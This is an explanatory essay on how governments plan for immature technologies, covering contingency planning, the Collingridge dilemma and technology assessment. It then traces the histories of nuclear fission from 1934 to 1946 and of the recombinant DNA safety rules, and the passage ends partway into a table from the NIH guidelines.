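# How governments plan for transformative technologies before they mature

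## What it means to plan for a technology that does not yet exist

Governments sometimes act on a technology before it works, or before anyone can buy it. They fund its development, prepare defences against it, restrict it, or pass laws that will matter only if it arrives. Governments have acted early on six technologies: nuclear fission (splitting heavy atoms, which drives reactors and atomic bombs), recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms), research on human embryos, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre), quantum computers able to break common encryption, and advanced AI (AI that matches or exceeds expert humans across most intellectual work, including AI research).

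Officials who plan for a technology that does not yet exist have no records of its past effects, unlike a city preparing for floods, which can study earlier floods. They depend on predictions, sometimes from the people who hope to build the technology. They also cannot know their lead time, which is the period between the first official action on a technology and its practical arrival.

### The parts of a contingency plan

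A contingency plan is a decision prepared in advance for an event that may not happen. It states who acts, on what signal, and with what powers and resources. *Contingency planning* (2017), a glossary entry from the United Nations disaster-risk office (UNDRR), defines the term similarly, covering institutional roles, resources and arrangements set up beforehand, and adds that plans need regular updating and exercises.

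In Britain, *The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (Contingency Planning) Regulations 2005* (2005) require bodies such as councils, police forces and ambulance services to include in their emergency plans a procedure for deciding whether an emergency has occurred. The procedure must identify the person who decides, or give a way to find that person, and must list whom to consult beforehand and whom to inform afterwards. The plan must also provide for exercises and staff training. The Cabinet Office's guidance, *Chapter 5 (Emergency Planning) of Emergency Preparedness, Revised Version* (2011), adds that the decision will usually fall to the holder of a particular post, so a plan need not lapse when one official leaves.

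The trigger and the legal powers in a plan need more work for a new technology than for a flood. The trigger is the observable event or measurement that puts the plan into effect. Rising water is easy to notice, but a technology often arrives gradually, so planners have to decide in advance what counts as arrival. Police can already close a flooded road, but a ministry may have no legal authority over a machine that no statute mentions. Legislators can fill that gap with an enabling clause, which lets ministers or a regulator permit or restrict something later without a new law.

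Take an invented example. Chemists expect that a desktop machine will one day make almost any medicine from cheap ingredients. No such machine exists. A health ministry fears that people will use it to make opioids at home, and writes a plan with six parts:

- the foreseen event: a machine on general sale that can make opioids without a chemist's help
- the trigger: a government laboratory makes any one of ten listed drugs on a machine that costs less than £5,000
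- the responsible body: the head of the medicines regulator, who consults the police first and informs the health minister afterwards
- the legal power: an enabling clause under which the minister can require a licence to sell the machine
- the resources: twelve inspectors and £4 million in reserve
- the rehearsal: an exercise every two years, in which officials work through the first week after the trigger.

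A forecast would give the ministry only a probability and a date, such as an even chance of a working machine by 2045, and would not require anyone to act if it came true. A research programme would pay chemists to study or build the machine, whether or not it ever reached the shops. A general precaution, such as employing more toxicologists in hospitals, would help with many kinds of poisoning and would need no trigger. Such a precaution is usually a low-regret measure, meaning that it is worth taking even if the foreseen technology comes late or never.

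The Cabinet Office distinguishes generic plans, which serve for a wide range of emergencies, from specific plans, which cover cases where the generic arrangements would probably fall short. It notes that a specific plan usually relies on a generic one. For example, the ministry's inspectors would be of little use without ordinary overdose care in hospitals. The six-part definition is strict, and much early government action will not meet all of it, but it is useful for showing which part is missing.

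### Build, protect or regulate

A government can prepare to build a technology, to protect against it, or to regulate it. To build the drug machine, the ministry would pay a state laboratory to make the first one, perhaps so that hospitals had it before criminals did. To protect against it, the ministry would stock overdose antidotes and train ambulance crews to recognise home-made drugs, but would leave the machine alone. To regulate it, the ministry would decide who may make, sell or own one. *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* covers both building and regulating. In it, the U.S. Congress wanted better information for cases where the government might consider "support for, or management or regulation of" a technology.

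A programme can develop a technology even though its sponsors describe its work as regulation. Suppose a ministry opens a Centre for Safe Drug Synthesis to write safety rules for a drug-making machine that does not yet exist. The director reasonably argues that nobody can write rules for a machine they do not understand, and hires chemists to build prototypes. Five years later the centre has three working prototypes and no draft rules. A programme's name is therefore weak evidence of its purpose. Better evidence is how many of its staff write rules, how many build, and whether anyone in it has the authority to stop the building.

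### The Collingridge dilemma

Regulators of a new technology face a problem of timing known as the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at Aston University, described in the 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young and easy to steer, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify steering it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge wrote in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

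Collingridge attributes the power problem to entrenchment, in which other technologies, businesses and habits grow up around the new one, so that changing it means changing them too. In the drug machine's first year, a licensing rule would inconvenience a few start-ups, but the ministry would have no overdoses to cite in support of it. By the fifteenth year it has the overdose figures, but rural clinics and a large industry depend on the machine.

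Collingridge himself gave the main reply, which is that governments cannot predict accurately and so should prefer decisions whose mistakes they can find quickly and undo cheaply. Genus and Stirling describe several ways to do this. A government can keep more than one technical option open, choose options with low fixed costs when it does not know what a correction would cost, and be wary of projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure. For the drug machine, this might mean licences that expire after three years and rules that the regulator can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in.

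Collingridge also described a trap for planners, the "hedging circle". Energy planners expect demand to grow and build power stations just in case. Consumers adjust to the larger supply and use more electricity, so the forecast appears to have been right. Similarly, a government that builds a technology because it expects the technology to arrive can help make that expectation come true.

One objection to the reply, made by Liebert and Schmidt (2010) in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, is that strict use of Collingridge's criteria could end the development of new technologies altogether. Genus and Stirling find that Collingridge does not explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people would gain real influence over it. Correction also requires the first mistake to be visible and survivable, so a revisable licence is little help against a single,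 irreversible harm.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, by the law professor Edward Parson, argues that the dilemma is less disabling in practice than its starkest versions imply. Regulators often already know how a new factory's pollutants will behave, even if it uses a new process. With nuclear power and aviation, knowledge of rare accidents was poor, but control was strong because the facilities were few or highly standardised, the operators were competent, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety as such. Where the danger came from scientific research itself, public funders could attach conditions or call a pause, though Parson admits that luck may explain the good outcomes in some of these cases.

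Other cases in Parson's account are more difficult. Sometimes scientists discover that a familiar substance causes harm in a way they hadn't known about, as they did with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Sometimes the harm depends mainly on how people choose to use an invention. And some technologies, including nanotechnology and AI in Parson's view, have names so broad that a rule is likely to cover too much or too little. For such cases, Parson advises acting on weaker evidence, with controls that regulators can later adjust, and giving technically competent bodies more authority. Parson accepts that this would raise serious questions about accountability and democratic legitimacy.

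### Technology assessment and the policy window

Technology assessment tries to address the information half of the dilemma through organised study of a technology's likely consequences, done to inform public decisions. The term first appeared in a report of 17 October 1966 by a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Document of the Day* (2009). The subcommittee, under Representative Emilio Daddario, wanted an "early warning" system for both good and bad effects. Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. The office produced about 750 studies and papers before Congress ended its funding in 1995, amid complaints that it was slow and duplicated other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. An assessment does not specify what would trigger action, and it gives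 no one the power to act. In an introduction to the method, the Congressional Research Service stressed that an assessment neither decides whether to use a technology nor provides a way to halt one. Parson judges that such exercises have rarely achieved their original aim of informing collective decisions about risk in advance.

The idea of a policy window helps explain when governments can get the power to act. The American political scientist John Kingdon introduced it in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He argued that a proposal has its best chance when officials recognise a problem, a workable solution is already in circulation, and the political mood is favourable. These conditions usually develop separately, but a disaster or a change of government can briefly bring them together, and people with a draft ready can then get it into law. The health minister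 in the example may fail for years to interest parliament in a machine that does not exist, then have a few months to act after the first widely reported death. A poor draft can become law in that period as easily as a good one. If parliament has already passed an enabling clause, the minister depends less on such a window because the power to act is already in law.

### How rare early action is

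AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term future of AI, went looking for historical cases of people who acted on a serious threat at least a decade ahead. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) took 10 to 20 hours and covered 20 leads. One researcher spent about half an hour on each and scored it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, which AI Impacts then combined with these weights:

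| Criterion | What raised a case's score | Weight (out of 44) |
|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | action long before the threat | 20 |
| Feedback | little chance to learn from results along the way | 10 |
| Complex prediction | a solution that rested on a complicated forecast | 5 |
| Novelty | a threat unlike earlier ones | 3 |
| Severity | a threat of global importance | 2 |
| Scientific concern | little concern among scientists at large | 2 |
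| Specificity | a solution of little use for anything else | 2 |

The benchmark, with a score of 7.24, was Leo Szilard, the physicist who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and tried to keep it secret. None of the 20 leads was clearly as prescient, and the average score was 5.6. Antibiotic resistance came closest, at 7.11, based on a warning Alexander Fleming gave in 1945.

AI Impacts thought that six cases might qualify on further study. It discusses Fleming's warning, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, preparations for solar storms, efforts to save the Cavendish banana from a fungus, and Open Quantum Safe, a project to develop encryption that resists quantum computers. The sixth case seems to be a 2006 conference on the same encryption problem, but the researcher had too little information to score it.

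The ranking is very rough. For more than half of the cases, the researcher's upper estimate was higher than Szilard's score. We can conclude only that a quick search by people who wanted to find a match for Szilard found no clear one.

The criteria probably also fail to identify foresight, since none of them covers whether the prediction was right. *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book predicting mass famine, scored 5.99, although AI Impacts regards the prediction as wrong. The 1975 Asilomar Conference, where biologists agreed on safety precautions for recombinant DNA, scored 5.70. The gap is well within the margin of error, so the criteria rate the two about equally, which a measure of foresight should not do.

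The criteria were meant to find cases of foresight that few scientists shared. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) used an earlier version, which explicitly required "low scientific concern", because critics had suggested that work on AI safety has these features and that efforts with these features seldom succeed. A warning that most scientists share therefore scores lower, even though a government has better reason to act on it.

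Yet loneliness in that sense hardly affects the result. Its weight is only 2 out of 44, so going from general alarm to general indifference changes a score by less than half a point, while feedback can change it by about 2.3 points. People who could learn as they went lose more points, though Collingridge advised governments to work that way. A ministry that planned well by taking small steps and correcting them would therefore score worse. The survey is best read as evidence that early action without feedback is rare. It is much weaker evidence of how often governments act early by ordinary means, and several of its leads, such as Ehrlich's book, were not government actions.

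AI Impacts found that feedback was common in the cases it studied. They averaged only 3.8 for lack of feedback, and none scored above 7. Even people preparing for Hurricane Katrina had earlier hurricanes to learn from. AI Impacts left open whether people preparing for advanced AI can expect similar feedback.

### Four questions for each case

A score of this kind leaves out much of what matters about a government's decision. Four plainer questions apply to every case, from fission to advanced AI:

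1. What did people foresee? A correct guess that a technology would come is different from a correct guess about its harms, and officials may have had one without the other.
2. Who carried the message? Scientists, investors and members of an advisory body (a panel of outsiders whom a government appoints to advise it, usually without power to decide) may all know the subject well and still want different things from the government.
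3. What did the government decide? The answer should separate building, protecting and regulating, and should record which parts of a contingency plan existed on the day.
4. What would have happened otherwise? If the drug machine arrives and few people overdose, the licensing rule may have worked, or the machine may have been too expensive to misuse. A country that had the machine and no rule would be the best comparison. Where no such country exists, the answer has to rest on what companies, scientists and officials were already about to do.

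## Nuclear fission: from a secret patent to a government programme, 1934 to 1942

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany when Hitler took power, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so atomic nuclei do not repel them. Szilard reasoned that if some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, every reaction could start two more. About eighty doublings would reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium. He did not yet know of any element that behaved this way.

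### A patent on an unknown reaction

Szilard applied for a British patent in June 1934 and completed the application in April 1935. On the blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein examines the text and finds that it describes neither a bomb nor a working reactor. In one example, carbon absorbs a bound pair of neutrons and emits a single neutron, then beryllium absorbs the single neutron and emits another pair. This chain never grows, and nobody had shown that such pairs existed. In another example, one neutron produces two, but the reaction consumes energy. Wellerstein thinks a reader in 1935 could reasonably have dismissed the patent.

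Szilard offered the patent to the British government so that secrecy law would cover it. The War Office refused on 8 October 1935, and the Admiralty accepted in February 1936, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) quotes Szilard's warning to the government about explosives "many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs", but the Admiralty's acceptance led to no research. Wellerstein told Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that Szilard hoped a secret military patent would make British officials look closely at the idea and pay for experiments, and that he never expected a patent to stop the Germans.

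On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, because he could not make the process work. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a uranium nucleus splits in two when it absorbs a neutron. Szilard heard the news in January and, prepared by five years of thinking about chain reactions, cancelled his withdrawal by telegram. The patent had done nothing to prepare the British government for the discovery.

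### The drive to keep fission secret

Fission could sustain a chain reaction only if the splitting nucleus released neutrons. Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist who had just arrived at Columbia University, put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent and saw no need for secrecy. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected these neutrons.

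Szilard wanted to keep such results from Germany while still letting physicists get credit for their discoveries. He proposed that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted that secrecy was possible.

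Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to keep its results secret. It had already reported that fission releases neutrons, and on 22 April it published an estimate of how many. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and his team expected others to publish first, in which case it might not get the money to develop nuclear power. The team thought bombs were many years away. As far as it knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind the request, and Fermi had written to Joliot two days after Szilard without mentioning secrecy. A mistaken American press release also made it seem that the main result was already public.

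The April paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research programmes followed in both countries. Weart thinks the paper may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union.

A second attempt to keep fission research secret, in 1940, went better. In ordinary uranium, a chain reaction needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, which made graphite (a form of carbon) a suitable moderator. George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret. German physicists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. By that summer, Gregory Breit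 of the University of Wisconsin had persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them, though no government official had ordered this.

### Alexander Sachs and the letter to Roosevelt

In July 1939 Szilard calculated that uranium and graphite would probably sustain a chain reaction. He and another Hungarian physicist, Eugene Wigner, worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. They visited Albert Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen, and agreed that he would write to a Belgian minister and send a copy to the US State Department. Szilard felt uneasy about this plan and asked for advice from a fellow refugee, who sent him to Alexander Sachs.

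Sachs was an economist who advised the Lehman Corporation, a Wall Street investment company, and had worked for President Roosevelt's New Deal. He told Szilard that going to government departments was useless and that he would personally hand the president a letter from Einstein. The scientists' experience with the Navy supported this advice. The Navy had listened to Fermi in March and asked only to be kept informed. In July it told Szilard that it had almost no way to pay for such research.

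In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (1939), dated 2 August, Einstein warned that Germany could develop an atomic bomb and urged Roosevelt to consider a similar programme. Szilard added a memorandum. After two months in which nothing happened, Szilard, Wigner and Edward Teller, a third Hungarian physicist, decided to give Sachs two more weeks before trying someone else. The outbreak of war in Europe had made an appointment with Roosevelt hard to get. Sachs also wanted a long one so that he could read the material aloud, because he believed that public figures saw too much print to absorb another document, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017).

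On 11 October 1939 Sachs gave Roosevelt a summary in his own words, starting with nuclear power and medicine and ending with bombs. Roosevelt replied that Sachs wanted "to see the Nazis don't blow us up", and told an aide that the matter required action. But in the Department of Energy's account, *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about funding, and Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next day.

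Sachs therefore contributed by choosing whom to approach and by explaining the physics in a way a busy politician could follow. He also kept returning to the subject. In *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (1939), the president wrote that Sachs would work with a new committee on uranium. In April 1940 the committee's chairman wanted to leave Szilard and Fermi out of a meeting because the subject was secret. Sachs objected, and both men attended. Sachs also approached the Belgian mining company about ore. On 11 May 1940 he wrote to Roosevelt to ask for more money and for a non-profit body to direct the research, in a letter of which Szilard kept a copy.

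Sachs had access to Roosevelt, but he had no budget and no authority over the committee. He also could not settle whether a bomb was possible, because no physicist yet knew. Roosevelt answered a second appeal in the spring of 1940 by arranging another meeting. Sachs's importance may be overstated, since much of the story comes from his own account to a Senate committee after the war, as JTA's *Einstein Revealed as Prime Mover in Development of Atomic Bomb* reported.

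### The Briggs committee

Roosevelt's Advisory Committee on Uranium had three official members. The chairman was Lyman Briggs, a physicist who directed the National Bureau of Standards. The other two, Colonel Keith Adamson and Commander Gilbert Hoover, came from the weapons branches of the Army and Navy. The committee first met on 21 October 1939, and its guests included Sachs, Szilard, Wigner and Teller.

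The scientists had planned to ask only for the government's endorsement, which would help them raise money from private foundations. When Adamson, the Army's representative, asked what they needed, Szilard said that graphite would cost about $2,000 and that further experiments might bring the total to $6,000. Adamson replied at length that morale wins wars, and that it usually takes two wars to establish whether a new weapon is effective. Wigner remarked that in that case the Army's budget could perhaps be cut. Adamson then told them they could have the $2,000.

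Szilard's written plan was much more ambitious. In *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (1939), a memorandum for Briggs dated 26 October, he described a graphite pile about four metres on each side, weighing about 100 metric tons and containing 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide. The graphite would cost $33,000 to $53,000, depending on its purity, and 20 tons of oxide would cost about $100,000. He also wanted up to 50 tons of oxide readily available in the country.

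Szilard advised against paying for the pile until someone had measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons:

- If absorption was high, the experiment was bound to fail and nobody need start it.
- If it was very low, everyone would favour going ahead at once.
- If it was in between, the government should build the pile anyway, because even a failure would show that other countries could not easily produce a chain reaction either.

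This was close to a contingency plan. It had a foreseen event, a measurable trigger and a list of materials, which Szilard suggested getting suppliers to promise in advance. But it gave nobody the authority or money to act once the measurement was made.

On 1 November the committee recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. The first $6,000 arrived in February 1940, according to the physicist Henry Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. Szilard recalled that between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940 nobody in the United States ran an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium.

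By 15 May 1940 the Columbia group had found that carbon absorbed fewer neutrons than physicists had thought. Szilard's plan called for a large pile at this point, but in June an advisory group recommended about $140,000 for further measurements and a smaller trial pile. According to Szilard, Briggs announced that the group would dissolve after the meeting because Congress might investigate if the project failed, and it would look bad if the advice had come from people who were not long-standing citizens. Neither Szilard nor Fermi was a citizen. Columbia received a $40,000 contract in November.

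Caution explains some of this delay. The pile Szilard and Fermi had in mind would have been far too big to use as a bomb, and the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) records that in 1939 Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". In *Memorandum of Leo Szilard* (1939), which Sachs gave to Roosevelt with Einstein's letter, Szilard admitted that nobody knew whether a bomb was possible. He expected any bomb to be too heavy for an aircraft, so an attacker would have to bring it into a port by boat. An official who accepted all of this could still see no reason to spend millions.

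The committee was also weak because it rarely met and depended on the Army and Navy for money. In June 1940 Roosevelt placed it under the new National Defense Research Committee, run by Vannevar Bush, an influential science administrator. Bush had won the president's approval for the new committee in less than ten minutes, as France was falling. He removed the uranium committee's military members and barred foreign-born scientists from membership. The work still grew slowly. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, Smyth reports, while a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

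### The MAUD report

The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, written by two refugee physicists in Britain, set out how a small "super-bomb" might work. Only about one part in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits most readily. If engineers could separate enough uranium-235 from the rest, it would sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons. The bomb would need no moderator, and so no large pile of graphite.

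The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to examine the idea. Its July 1941 report contained the figures that the Americans had lacked. The table draws on the text published by the Nuclear Museum and on the summary in the museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*.

| | Szilard's two memoranda, 1939 | MAUD report, 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | a pile of uranium and graphite; a bomb only if fast neutrons could sustain a reaction | a bomb with about 25 lb (11 kg) of uranium-235 |
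| Delivery | probably by boat | by existing aircraft |
| Force | far beyond existing weapons, with no figure | equal to 1,800 tons of TNT |
| Cost | about $133,000 to $153,000 in materials for a test pile | about £5 million for a plant that could supply three bombs a month |
| Date | none | about two years |

The MAUD report reached the United States when opinion there was turning against a bomb. By 1941, Wellerstein told Grace, American reviewers thought that reactors were probably feasible but that bombs would take too much effort for the current war. A National Academy of Sciences review dated 11 July disappointed Bush. Several days later, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he and the chemist James Conant received a draft of the MAUD report from their liaison office in London. Briggs also received a copy but did not pass it on. A British emissary who came to find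 out what had happened to that copy spent the visit persuading senior American scientists instead.

Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt and Vice-President Henry Wallace that autumn, and explained how uncertain the predictions were. Roosevelt agreed to a bigger programme with a new organisation, a special source of money and a full exchange of information with Britain. Bush also wanted an American check on the results, so he asked the Academy's committee, which had not seen the British report, to estimate how much uranium a bomb would need and how destructive it would be. On 6 November the committee reported that fission explosives might become the predominant factor in military action within a few years (National Academy of Sciences, 1941). Its estimates were more conservative than the British ones, but Bush thought them good enough to go ahead.

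Bush's organisation announced the expanded programme just before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. In January 1942 Roosevelt secretly gave tentative approval to build a bomb, according to the Department of Energy. By late 1942 the Army was in charge of construction. A programme estimate held by the National Security Archive put the total cost at about $400 million and the start of production around the beginning of 1945. The project cost about $2 billion and produced its first bomb in July 1945. Wellerstein considers the date's accuracy partly a coincidence, because the engineers did not follow the route Bush had expected.

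Other things changed in 1941 besides the MAUD report. Glenn Seaborg identified plutonium, a second possible bomb material that reactors could make, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley where Seaborg worked, campaigned for faster progress. American entry into the war was also looking more likely. But the report set out a project with a cost and a date, where before there had been only a vague danger, and Bush, unlike Sachs, had the authority to organise such a project.

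### How much the early warning mattered

Szilard was the benchmark for foresight in the AI Impacts survey, and Grace, who co-founded that group, had already examined his record in detail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, published her study in 2015, partly to see whether the episode held lessons for AI. MIRI's *New report* lists five conclusions:

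1. Szilard made several correct and important predictions, including that a chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones.
2. His patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military.
3. His other secrecy efforts did better and kept many sensitive results out of print, until Joliot's publication largely ended them and led several powers to start weapons programmes.
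4. His efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, though this may not have mattered, because that project fell far behind for other reasons.
5. The letter led Roosevelt to create the uranium committee, but the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration.

The third conclusion needs some correction. Weart describes the programmes that followed Joliot's paper as research into nuclear energy, which fell short of a weapons programme. He also shows that the secrecy campaign revived in 1940 and had its most important results then. Wellerstein considers this campaign Szilard's most important contribution because it got physicists used to reviewing papers for security. The government later took over and extended the practice, and the secrecy lasted much longer than its founders had intended.

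Historians disagree more about the letter. The Nuclear Museum has "no doubt" that it was vital, and traces the Manhattan Project back to it. Wellerstein thinks that without the letter the first bomb would have been ready at about the same time. The Naval Research Laboratory was already interested in fission, and he thinks another part of the government would soon have set up a similar committee. He admits that this is speculation.

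The spending figures support Wellerstein, and so does the British case. Einstein wrote no letter to Britain's leader, yet British scientists produced a usable bomb design before the Americans did. Einstein's letter to the American president probably still had some effect. The $6,000 grant bought graphite for the carbon measurement, and the reactors that later made plutonium used graphite as their moderator. The committee also brought in scientists who might otherwise have gone to other war work. The letter may have brought some of this work forward by a few months, but there is little evidence that it decided whether the United States would build a bomb.

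### Preparing for a world with the bomb

The government's early decisions were about building a bomb. Szilard had also proposed securing uranium ore and restricting publication, but neither measure dealt with what would happen once several countries had bombs.

During the war Szilard, Bohr and Bush worried about an arms race, and Bush pressed Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, to support international control. In June 1945 a group of Chicago scientists, led by James Franck and including Szilard, wrote the Franck report. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race more likely, and recommended first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries. The government's scientific advisers rejected a demonstration within days. Szilard then organised a petition, which neither Stimson nor President Truman saw before the bombing of Hiroshima.

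A detailed American plan for international control came only in March 1946, when Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed an international agency to run the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). They expected other countries to master the technology anyway, so they thought sharing it would only end the American monopoly sooner (extract in the Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*). In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. The Baruch Plan added penalties that no country could veto, and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

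Earlier planning might not have changed this, since the Soviet Union already had a bomb project during the war and little reason to trust American promises. But the United States did little to find out. Almost six years passed between Roosevelt's first committee and the first explosion, yet Stimson did not set up a committee to advise on postwar policy until May 1945, about two months before the explosion.

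## Recombinant DNA: safety rules written before there was a biotechnology industry

In 1972 and 1973 American biologists found an easy way to make recombinant DNA, a process called gene splicing. By the summer of 1974 some of them had called a halt to certain experiments and asked the government for safety rules. Unlike Szilard, who had tried to keep fission results out of print while the experiments went on, the biologists published their results and paused the experiments they feared. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, issued its rules in June 1976, two months after Genentech was founded to exploit the technique.

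### What gene splicing does, and what biologists feared

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for one protein. To move a gene between species, a biologist cuts the DNA of both at particular points with a bacterial protein called a restriction enzyme. Some of these enzymes leave "sticky" ends, which fit the ends of any other DNA that the same enzyme has cut. When the biologist mixes the two sets of fragments, pieces from one species join pieces from the other, and a second enzyme seals the joints.

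One of the pieces is usually a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its own chromosome. The biologist puts the altered plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the plasmid whenever the cell divides. This produces a clone, a population of identical cells that all carry the foreign gene (NIH, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement*, 1976).

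The usual host for recombinant DNA was *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. In 1971 the laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes into it from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack feared that a gut bacterium carrying cancer genes might escape and spread among people. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

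Nobody knew whether the danger was real. Several million people had already received SV40 by accident in contaminated polio vaccine, with no sign of extra cancers, but a firm answer would have required a fuller study. Biologists also worried about giving bacteria the ability to make a toxin or to resist antibiotics that still worked against them.

### Two letters and a pause

In spring 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics and grew the hybrid in *E. coli*. Boyer described the work that June at a conference on nucleic acids in New Hampshire. The method was simple enough for many laboratories to use. Attendees still present on the last morning voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, and to publish the letter. The conference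 chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, warned of new plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and asked for a committee to study the problem.

The Academy chose Berg to lead the group, which met for one day in April 1974 and published its own letter in July. The group asked scientists worldwide to defer experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting for early 1975. NIH established the committee in October 1974.

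The pause had no legal force, but Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that everyone observed it, including scientists who disagreed with it. Most work with recombinant DNA could continue. Grace notes that the group kept the list of paused experiments short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

### The meeting at Asilomar

About 150 people met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Nearly all were molecular biologists, and about 60 came from outside the United States. Berg chose the final guest list. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

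David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military uses of the technique, according to Yi (2025) in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. The organisers did not invite Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, though they had considered it. A group called Science for the People sent an open letter saying that biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

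Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH later that year, gives the most detailed account in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He describes biologists arguing for two days over how dangerous each kind of experiment was, with hardly any data to settle the matter. Sydney Brenner, from Cambridge in England, persuaded many of them that, besides relying on laboratory walls, they could weaken the bacteria and plasmids so that they would die outside the laboratory.

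On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on a say. One described how courts might hold them liable for injuries, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing their rules. The organisers stayed up that night drafting a statement. The next morning the meeting agreed by a large majority that work should resume with safeguards, then approved the whole statement with four or five votes against. Cohen objected that he could not support a statement whose final wording he had not seen. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, also voted no, although he had signed the letter calling for the pause.

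The NIH committee met the following day and adopted the statement as interim rules.

### How the NIH guidelines worked

The committee took until December 1975 to write its own rules, voting item by item on three competing drafts. Fredrickson then held a public hearing, which some scientists resented, and issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

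The rules matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes two scales.

Physical containment had four levels, P1 to P4. P1 required the ordinary good practice of a microbiology laboratory. P2 and P3 added special procedures and equipment, such as safety cabinets and lower air pressure than in the rest of the building. P4 required an isolated facility of the kind built for the most dangerous germs.

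Biological containment had three levels, EK1 to EK3. EK1 used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the human bowel, with plasmids or viruses that were unlikely to spread. For EK2, biologists had to weaken the bacterium, the plasmid or virus, or both, and show in laboratory tests that the foreign DNA would hardly ever survive elsewhere. EK3 required the same result from tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

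An experiment had to meet a set level on each scale, so that one barrier would still work if the other failed. The table shows the levels for "shotgun" experiments, in which a biologist cuts up all of an organism's DNA and inserts the unsorted fragments into *E. coli*.

| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
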